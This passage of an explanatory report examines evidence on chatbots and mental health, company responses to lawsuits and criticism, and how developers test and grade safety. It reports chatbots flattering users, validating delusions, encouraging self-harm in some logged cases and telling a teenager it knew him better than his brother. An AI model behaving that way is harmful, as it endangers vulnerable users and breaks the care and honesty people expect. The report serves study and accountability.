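Small changes in definition matter for the same reason. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get their model to distinguish roleplay from sincere statements, and they warn that users may refer to suicide in euphemisms. Suppose a company widened its definition to include another 5 conversations in every 10,000, such as those with gloomy song lyrics or vague remarks about being tired of life. This would reclassify only 0.05% of conversations, but it would raise an estimate of 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. OpenAI's suicide figures use two definitions. The figure of 0.15%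 of users covers only explicit indicators, while the figure of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit ones.

Somebody also has to read the false flags. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, the imaginary 99% detector would produce about 12 million false flags along with 119,000 correct ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that reads through millions of messages and cannot keep up. A company can reduce the number of flags by flagging only the clearest cases, but then it will miss more real ones. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports a failure consistent with a threshold set too high, though a software fault could look the same from outside.

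### What hospital records add

Psychiatrists have also tried counting cases in patient records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, then read the matches. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse.

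The researchers write that their figure converges with OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence, since the percentages are all small and measure different things. The researchers' figure is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whom a chatbot seemed to harm. OpenAI's figures are shares of all users who show signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause.

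A Danish search is a better comparison. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 (0.07%) whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences. These included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other problems as well as delusions. Only 11 of the 38 were mainly cases of delusion, about 0.02% of the patients screened, which is much closer to Vanderbilt's figure. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, thinks the 38 are only a small part of the total. He is probably right that many cases are missing, since a case appears only if the patient mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down. But the records also showed 32 patients using chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and other cases like these would go unrecorded for the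 same reason.

Bergson and colleagues also tried to classify the chatbot's role. They judged it an "amplifier" in 18 of the 28 cases, meaning that it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. They called it a "catalyst" in only three, meaning that it brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. On this evidence, a chatbot more often worsens an illness than creates one. However, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, when it must be very difficult to tell a symptom that was already emerging from one that the chatbot set off.

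Most of the cases (24) date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers link this to the model's known sycophancy but acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. The timing is weak evidence because many more people were using chatbots by then and clinicians had begun to hear about the problem. Most cases would probably be recent whichever model people had used.

### The families' argument and OpenAI's answer

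Saying that a chatbot caused a death means that the person would have lived, or probably would have, without it. To argue this, the families start with the chat logs. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for Adam Raine's parents, told Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and that it "pushed him along" on the night he died.

Replies like those the families allege also appear in chat logs that lawyers did not select. Moore and colleagues identified 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases, though one passage of the paper gives 17%. The 19 users in the study had volunteered because they felt harmed, so these rates do not apply to users in general.

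The families also argue that the chatbot isolates users from people who might step in. In March 2025 Adam wrote to ChatGPT that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. ChatGPT answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. By then, according to his parents' complaint, he was spending about four hours a day on it. If that reply made him less likely to talk to his brother, it did harm without mentioning suicide, and a filter for dangerous instructions would not catch it.

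Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* has some of the best evidence for the claim that companies design chatbots to keep people talking. Before OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o known internally as HH, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reported that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI gave more weight to its strong performance metrics and released it. HH was the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. Its release shows how the company weighed such warnings, but it came about two weeks after Adam's death and so cannot have affected him.

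The logs also offer some support. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people enjoying a long conversation may be more likely to say something romantic.

In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI says that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT. If true, this is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT turned a healthy boy suicidal. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that ChatGPT made a vulnerable boy's condition worse, which is the kind of effect the Vanderbilt researchers thought had occurred in most of their cases of psychosis. OpenAI also says that Adam broke its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. That is relevant to blame, but has no bearing on how the replies affected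 him.

On the more than 100 crisis referrals, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt harmful engagement.

Juries will also have to consider whether heavy use is a cause or a symptom of mental illness. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson compares this to the old argument over whether cannabis causes psychosis. He expects companies to argue that a plaintiff's excessive use resulted from a mental illness that arose independently. Someone becoming manic may well stay up all night typing to a chatbot, and the conversation could then make the mania worse. In that case, both sides would be partly right.

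Individual cases rarely let anyone separate these possibilities. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from the conversations, which most clinicians never see. But drugs had induced his mania, and no record could show how he would have fared on the same drugs without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that reports like this can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

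Lawsuits have the same problem because they have no comparison group. If more than a million people a week raise suicide with ChatGPT, some of them will die soon afterward even if every reply is perfect, and their families will find the conversations. But people don't sue when a chatbot persuades a relative to call a doctor. A jury can still reasonably decide that particular replies contributed to a particular death, but no number of such verdicts will show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

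### What randomized trials have found

Randomized trials deal with this by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that few studies have examined the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health. It describes a 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, that compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one. MIT Media Lab's *what openai did when chatgpt users lost touch with reality* recounts that the trial's worrying findings about heavy users led safety researchers at OpenAI to propose nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, while others at the company thought the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later.

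In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and one topic, either their emotions or politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

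The warmer versions made people more attached to the AI than the colder versions did. Distress at parting from it and the intention to seek AI companionship were each about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. But the warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

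The researchers also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. For warm versions and emotional conversations combined, the number is 11. The pattern comes from participants' ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

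Every participant in this trial used AI, so it compares kinds of chatbot and cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. Kirk and colleagues also followed another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they did not assign people at random between that group and the month-long one. A smaller trial, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes, had a proper control group. It assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few people, it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

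These results do not contradict the families' accounts. The average effect would be near zero if chatbots did very little to anyone, but also if they helped many people slightly and harmed a few severely. Trials of this size are too small to show which is true. If a month of use caused psychosis in 1 person in 10,000, the expected number of cases would be 0.2 among 2,028 participants and 120,000 among 1.2 billion users. The participants also had short, monitored conversations, whereas Brooks's lasted 300 hours over three weeks.

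### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence that chatbots help people comes from products built for that purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish among students at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but significantly faster among students with the app. Moore and colleagues cite another trial, of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which a generative AI chatbot reduced symptoms significantly compared with a waiting list. That trial doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a therapist.

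These results should not be credited to ChatGPT or Character.AI, since neither is a structured program for a particular condition. But people still use general chatbots for mental health issues. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had done so. In a survey Kirk and colleagues conducted before their trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products.

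The results for older people are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomized trials that measured loneliness in a total of 190 participants. The average effect was a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23.

A survey of older adults in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found less loneliness among those who used AI for companionship, but among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. As with harm, the direction of causation is unclear. The AI may ease loneliness, or people who are already less lonely may be more willing to try it.

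### The data that only companies hold

Larger academic trials would help, but companies already hold some of the most useful evidence. When a company tests a new version on randomly chosen users before releasing it to everyone, it is in effect running a randomized trial, potentially with far more people than any university could recruit. It could check whether signs of crisis were more common among users who got the new version than among those who didn't. It also has complete conversations, including those of people who never complained, along with records of what it flagged and the date of every change to the model.

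Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that ended without injury. Researchers could use the borderline cases to see what distinguishes conversations that go wrong from similar ones that don't, which they can't do by studying only the 19 logs from people who were harmed.

OpenAI has instead offered up to $2 million in research grants. In an essay carried by UC Riverside, scientists who study developmental psychology and AI call this "grantwashing". Individual grants run from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. The scientists' main complaint is that OpenAI is withholding records of its systems and of how people use them, which they say would contribute more than the money.

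Even those records would be incomplete. A company can see that a user stopped writing, but usually not whether the person got better, deleted the app, went into the hospital or died. Hospitals and coroners know about admissions and deaths, but they rarely have the conversations. Measuring how much harm chatbots cause would mean linking the two sets of records, under strict privacy protections, for people who came to harm and for many who did not.

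## How do developers respond to criticism, and what do their assurances promise?

Chatbot companies rarely respond to a public complaint by releasing the records that could settle it. Instead they offer sympathy, a new feature, a panel of experts, a statistic or a research grant. Sometimes they withdraw a model or bar a group of users, and in court they dispute the critic's evidence or cite their terms of use. A few of these responses include commitments that an outsider could later check, but others promise almost nothing. OpenAI has used nearly all of these responses since 2025, usually in writing, so its record is the easiest to follow.

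### OpenAI's first answer

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on August 26, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" weighed heavily on it, but it did not name Adam, identify the cases, or discuss whether ChatGPT had contributed to them. This expression of sympathy is humane and probably what any lawyer would advise, but it contains no commitment that the company could later be shown to have broken.

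In the rest of the post, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It also admitted that its filters had let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. Outside testers could use these details to decide where to look for failures. But OpenAI gave no figures, so parents could not tell how long a conversation had to be before the safeguards weakened, or how often that happened.

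OpenAI also listed its plans, and the verb it used for each was a fairly good guide to what happened next. It said it would "soon introduce" parental controls, and did so five weeks later. It was "researching" how to keep ChatGPT's behavior reliable across separate conversations, and in May 2026 it announced safety summaries to help with this. It was "considering" letting people choose someone ChatGPT could contact in severe cases. Six months after OpenAI listed these plans, its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) still described a version for adults as coming "soon". OpenAI was also "exploring" how to connect people with certified therapists, but neither that February update nor the May announcement mentions the idea.

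None of these is a broken promise, because exploring an idea doesn't commit a company to carrying it out. But a worried parent in August 2025 could easily have read the whole list as what ChatGPT was about to do.

### Parental controls

Anyone with two accounts can easily check most of the claims in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and if the teenager accepts, ChatGPT reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or turn off its memory, voice and image features.

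The extra protections applied only if a teenager's account was linked to a parent's. Teenagers did not get them if they declined the invitation to link accounts or if their parents had never heard of the feature. Teenagers with the most to hide presumably had the most reason to decline. A teenager could also unlink the accounts later, although OpenAI would notify the parent. OpenAI planned to close part of this gap by estimating users' ages, and it acknowledged that its guardrails were "not foolproof".

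OpenAI's promise about alerts seems to have narrowed. In September 2025 it wrote that it might sometimes raise a false alarm, but that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. By August 2026 it was promising notifications only "in limited high-risk situations", and testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute received none from more than a dozen newly linked accounts. OpenAI may have had good reasons to send fewer alerts, such as too many false alarms. But parents who remembered the first announcement would have expected the system to alert them when in doubt, and might have taken the absence of alerts as a sign that nothing was wrong.

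The September announcement also quoted Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who called the controls "a good starting point". A year later, his organization tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The two judgments are compatible, because Torney was praising a set of features on the day they came out, which is a much weaker endorsement than a good result from testing how the product behaves.

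### "Mitigated"

Some of OpenAI's critics wanted fewer safeguards. When the company began testing its routing system in September 2025, users noticed changes in GPT-4o's responses. Nick Turley acknowledged their "strong reactions" in the statement Willison reproduced.

On October 14, Sam Altman gave users who wanted fewer restrictions much of what they had asked for. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he wrote on X that "we have been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that OpenAI could therefore "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Verified adults would also be able to get erotica. Mitigating a problem only means making it less severe, so his first claim would be true if ChatGPT had improved at all. The second needs much more support, because whether relaxing restrictions is safe depends on how much risk is left.

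OpenAI published its percentages 13 days later, including the 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standard, so Altman probably had real results to support what he said. But the new figures make the August assurance look weaker. In August OpenAI had said GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. In October it reported that the previous version of GPT-5 had met the company's standard in only 27% of a new set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the updated version.

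Both statements can be true because the tests were different. But few people who heard about the improvement in August would have guessed that the improved model could fail nearly three-quarters of a harder test.

### The expert council

OpenAI introduced its council of outside advisers on the same day as Altman's post. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, most of them academics who study mental health or technology. Some had already advised the company on which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". The company is honest here about who is accountable, but this also means the council can't veto a launch.

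The council unanimously opposed OpenAI's plan for erotica, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, but the company said the feature was still coming. Its age check was also classifying about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let through as many as 12 million of them.

OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from all three groups. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the council's opposition would have been enough without the employees and investors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the company now wants to wait for long-term research, which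 is hard to reconcile with Altman's confidence five months earlier.

### Sympathy and the terms of use in court

OpenAI's answer to the Raine lawsuit in November 2025 combined several of the usual responses to criticism. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI offered the family its "deepest sympathies" and objected that their complaint included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The objection may well be fair, but a company that makes it should be willing to supply the missing context. OpenAI said it had filed the full transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive evidence it made public.

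In December OpenAI updated the post to say that the Raines had decided to keep only a selected portion of the transcripts under seal, and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest. The Raines had the strongest claim to privacy, yet they were willing to make public much of what OpenAI had sealed, citing its sensitivity. This weakens the privacy argument in their case, but it doesn't justify releasing the chats of other users who have not agreed.

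OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use drew the most anger. According to PC Gamer, the company attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

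Lawyers tend to list every defense they can, so perhaps no one at OpenAI really believes the use was "unforeseeable." The claim is hard to reconcile with the August post, in which OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people toward help. A company could hardly have spent more than two years preparing for a use it couldn't foresee. Terms of use also promise the user very little. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm makes a person in crisis responsible for protecting the product from misuse, when most people would expect the company to protect the user.

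In its February 2026 update, OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" until the facts emerged in court. That is reasonable advice about any single case that goes to trial, but companies may settle first, as Character.AI did with Megan Garcia and other families.

### Recognizing risk over time

By 2026 OpenAI was working on the problem it had admitted with long conversations. In February it said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May it announced the safety summaries, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Someone who develops a delusion that looks harmless, as Allan Brooks did, might therefore never trigger a summary.

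OpenAI reported that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It also rated the summaries for factual accuracy, giving them an average of 4.34 out of 5. By its own measure, the summaries were generally accurate but contained some errors. Those errors matter because a summary can change how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

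OpenAI's safety figures from October 2025 and May 2026 are very hard to reconcile. In October, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May, it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A rate that rises by half must have started at about 67% or lower, since it can't exceed 100%. Either the May test was harder or measured something different, or the models had become much worse in between. OpenAI had warned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". The two announcements alone don't show whether ChatGPT handled long conversations better in May than in October.

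The August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens mostly combined tools from the previous year. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) lists "Quiet Hours" as a new feature, but parents with linked accounts had been able to set quiet hours since September 2025. Counting announcements would therefore overstate how many protections OpenAI had added.

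### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI went much further than OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported on October 29 that the company would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Chief executive Karandeep Anand said he hoped the move "raises the bar for everybody else", according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

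The commitment is unusually clear because checking it doesn't require agreement on what counts as a good reply. Character.AI has broken it if a 15-year-old whose age the company knows can still hold an open-ended chat after November 25. Its effect depends on the age check the company announced at the same time, because a child who passes as an adult gets the adult product. The restriction also did nothing for adults. Six months later, Pennsylvania filed its complaint about the fake psychiatrist, a danger that had little to do with age.

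On the day Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. A year later it removed chats for minors altogether, which suggests that the company no longer trusted its filters, or at least doubted that it could defend them to regulators and courts.

A ban also has drawbacks for the teenagers it excludes. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls over blanket bans, which she thinks can cut children off from useful tools. She is writing about legislation, but a teenager who enjoyed harmless storytelling loses just as much when a company imposes the ban. Whether a ban leaves teenagers better off overall depends on how many the chats helped and how many they harmed, which nobody has measured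 well.

Character.AI may not stay in business to keep its commitment. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced on October 12 that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, and would wind down the platform if it found none. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) adds that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a license to its intellectual property. A buyer could have different views about teenage users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties over voluntary commitments, and a company changing hands in bankruptcy strongly supports that position.

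### Meta, xAI, Google and Anthropic

The other large developers have responded in many of the same ways, though their public statements on mental health are less detailed. Meta did not share the corrected version of its internal guide, so outsiders had to trust that it had fixed the text and that its chatbots followed it. In October 2025, Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters. Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*, reports that Meta planned to have them in place by early 2026. According to the internal records in New Mexico's lawsuit, Mark Zuckerberg had earlier opposed such controls, so outside pressure may have led Meta to announce controls that its own staff had been unable to secure.

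xAI's promise that Grok would no longer undress real people was specific enough for users to catch it failing, reportedly within a day. Elon Musk's assurance that the company fixes such bugs immediately is much safer for xAI, because a new failure can always count as the next bug.

Google's response to the Gavalas lawsuit was the most guarded. Google said that Gemini is designed to behave well but that AI models are not perfect, which is consistent with nearly anything Gemini might do.

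Anthropic publishes the instructions it gives Claude in its apps, which is better disclosure than a general assurance because anyone can read what the company told the model to do and see when the wording changes. But readers can't tell from the instructions alone how Claude answers a distressed teenager.

### The challenge from Steven Adler

Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when the company discovered that a customer's role-playing game was using its model to produce sexual stories, some involving children. OpenAI then banned erotic uses. When Altman announced their return, Adler objected in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that he believed OpenAI wanted its products to be safe, but Altman had given little evidence that the risks were gone. According to GMX, he asked elsewhere what an ordinary person could do "other than take the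 AI companies at their word".

Adler wants OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. The schedule is important because a company committed to one can't wait for good results. It must publish bad results too or explain why a report is missing. Adler also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't tested for sycophancy before releasing an update in April 2025 that flattered users, though the test would have cost less than $10 in computing. That test would have been much harder to skip if OpenAI had been obliged to report regularly on sycophancy.

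His complaint that OpenAI's October figures lacked the historical comparisons needed to show improvement is only partly right. OpenAI compared the new model's responses with those of earlier models, but it gave only one estimate of how many users showed signs of distress, so readers couldn't tell whether that number was rising or falling.

Adler wrote that xAI had published its safety framework late, that Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeared to have broken promises to release test data before major launches, and that Anthropic had softened its commitments to make them easier to meet. These lapses suggest that companies may not keep voluntary promises when a competitor is about to launch. They are weak evidence of how a company handles a distressed teenager, because such frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

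### The Georgetown critique

A week after OpenAI published its figures, three former federal consumer-protection officials, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, responded in a brief for Georgetown Law (2025). They objected that OpenAI had not explained the standards behind its "desired behavior", described its methods in detail or committed to regular updates. They also asked whether the clinicians OpenAI consulted were independent, and whether those clinicians could change anything when their advice conflicted with making money.

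Some of these objections go too far. The critics wrote that OpenAI did not explain why it had chosen its categories, but OpenAI said it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. The critics also suspected that clinicians had only evaluated the model afterward. According to OpenAI, some clinicians wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, which sounds more like helping to shape the model.

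The question about power was much better, and the dispute over erotica has since partly answered it by showing that OpenAI's advisers could object unanimously without immediately stopping the plan. Nguyen and her colleagues proposed several ways to give safety advice more weight, including naming an executive responsible for sycophancy, publishing who approved each release and separating safety decisions from revenue targets. They also asked how often a company's safety reviews had overridden its commercial priorities in the past year, which a company could answer with one number and without revealing any conversations.

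### What the companies can fairly reply

OpenAI can reply that it published figures in October 2025, when it had no general duty to do so, and that critics used them against it. If every disclosure brings worse headlines than silence, companies will have a reason to disclose less, which is a good argument for requiring the same figures from every developer. OpenAI also promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, but that promise does not commit it to publishing the results on any schedule. Its February and May 2026 posts did not update the weekly shares of users in distress.

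The companies also changed their products. Parental controls, safety summaries and Character.AI's restriction came after public criticism, and some may have prevented serious harm. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer business, said in November 2025 that "doing the right thing every single time is exceptionally hard" with 800 million weekly users, and that the company was trying to catch as much bad behavior as it could. She is surely right, but if some failures are inevitable, the public needs to know the failure rate, which a list of new features doesn't provide.

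Privacy is developers' strongest argument against giving researchers access to chats. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing a name from a long, intimate conversation may not make it anonymous. OpenAI cited privacy in August 2025 when it explained why it did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police. But the commercial value of chats complicates the argument. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a $10 million offer for a package of Character.AI's assets that includes users' chat histories, on the condition that the records can be transferred without asking users again. It would be strange if a buyer could obtain these conversations but researchers could not study them, even under strict controls.

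Adler's proposal doesn't require anyone to release chats. OpenAI published rates in October without exposing any users, and could do so every quarter. The Georgetown critics' call for "real-time disclosure of safety data" seems less practical, because a small change in a detector can alter the count of rare conversations by more than their true number. A quarterly report with fixed definitions would be more informative. If a company needed to change a definition, it could publish one quarter's results under both the old and new versions so that readers could still follow the trend.

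### Whether people believe the assurances

Surveys suggest that many Americans distrusted AI companies before most of these assurances were made. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Pew asked about AI in general, so the result doesn't show how many people believe a particular claim about a chatbot and suicide, or whether the new features and percentages developers have announced in the two years since have changed people's minds.

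After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, child safety specialists told Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products are accepted without scrutiny. The investor Mark Cuban had already expressed doubts when Altman announced the erotica plan. According to Fortune (2025), he doubted that OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough" and expected parents to keep their children off ChatGPT.

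Use has kept growing anyway. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users around the time of Cuban's warning, and Faisal reported 1.2 billion for December 2026. Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a Pew study cited by NBC Palm Springs. Some ChatGPT users may trust OpenAI completely, while others may find the product useful and assume that serious failures happen to other people.

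## How do developers test their chatbots, and what do the published numbers measure?

OpenAI's October 2025 report, the source of the "65-80%" claim, shows how self-reported tests work. OpenAI measured one ChatGPT update in three ways and got quite different percentages from each.

### Writing the standard

Testers first need a definition of a good answer. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the kinds of sensitive conversation with ChatGPT and the replies the company wants and doesn't want in each. Outside mental health experts review the definitions. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from an attachment to ChatGPT that crowds out a person's relationships or obligations.

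OpenAI also uses the guides to train the model. This is sensible, since training and testing should use the same standard, but it means the score mostly shows how well the model has learned OpenAI's standard. If a guide is wrong about what helps a delusional person, the training and the test will share the error, and the score will still go up.

A company can also change its scores substantially by grading strictly or leniently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, describes the company's grading of single harmful requests as deliberately conservative. Anthropic failed many replies about illegal drugs because they gave procedural detail, even though they also discouraged drug use. A more lenient company could have passed them.

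### Collecting hard prompts

OpenAI builds its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Ordinary conversations would make a poor test because almost any current model would pass nearly all of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the test cases are typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns already contain bad replies from past models, and the new model has to recover from them.

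To test its Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic wrote three kinds of artificial prompts: clearly risky requests, harmless requests on the same subjects, and ambiguous requests, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. The harmless requests are meant to identify models that score well on safety by refusing to discuss suicide at all, even with someone researching prevention.

A test built from an old model's failures can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose the two models each fail 1,000 of 10,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the 1,000 prompts the old model failed, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better. Real models tend to fail on similar prompts, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it could account for some of the improvement OpenAI reported.

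### Grading the answers

OpenAI tested each subject with more than 1,000 conversations and used another AI model to score the replies. This automated grader is cheap to run and can score every new version of ChatGPT against the same written policy, but it can also repeat the same mistake across the whole test.

Clinicians grade responses more slowly, and they often disagree with one another. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

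Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two clinicians who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each rejected a fifth at random would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair", but it did not publish how many responses they rejected, so readers can't tell how far above chance 71% is. It also did not report how often the automated grader agreed with the clinicians, which would show whether the grader is a good substitute for them.

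### Estimating from production traffic

OpenAI also estimates how the model behaves in real conversations. It has to find the relevant conversations among a huge number, then compare how often the replies fell short before and after an update. This measurement comes closest to what a parent would want to know because it involves real users.

It is also the hardest to interpret, because other things change at the same time as the model. OpenAI's estimate for self-harm covers a period when the company was rolling out both the new model and additional safeguards, so the model may account for only part of the improvement.

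### Three measurements of one update

The table shows what OpenAI reported for the version of GPT-5 it deployed on October 3, 2025. The second column is calculated from the first.

| Subject | Automated grader: compliance rate, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Fall in failures this implies | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o | Production traffic: estimated fall in non-compliant responses, compared with August GPT-5 |
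|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% | about 80% |

A compliance rate is the share of responses that meet the written standard, and the failure rate is the rest. The relative fall in failures is the old failure rate minus the new one, divided by the old one. For psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a relative fall of about 89% (65 ÷ 73). For self-harm, it fell from 23% to 9%, which is only 14 percentage points but a relative fall of 61%.

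The "65-80%" in OpenAI's headline is a relative change estimated from real conversations in production traffic, shown in the last column. The compliance rate for psychosis and mania coincidentally also rose by 65 percentage points, but that rise was measured on a set of deliberately difficult conversations.

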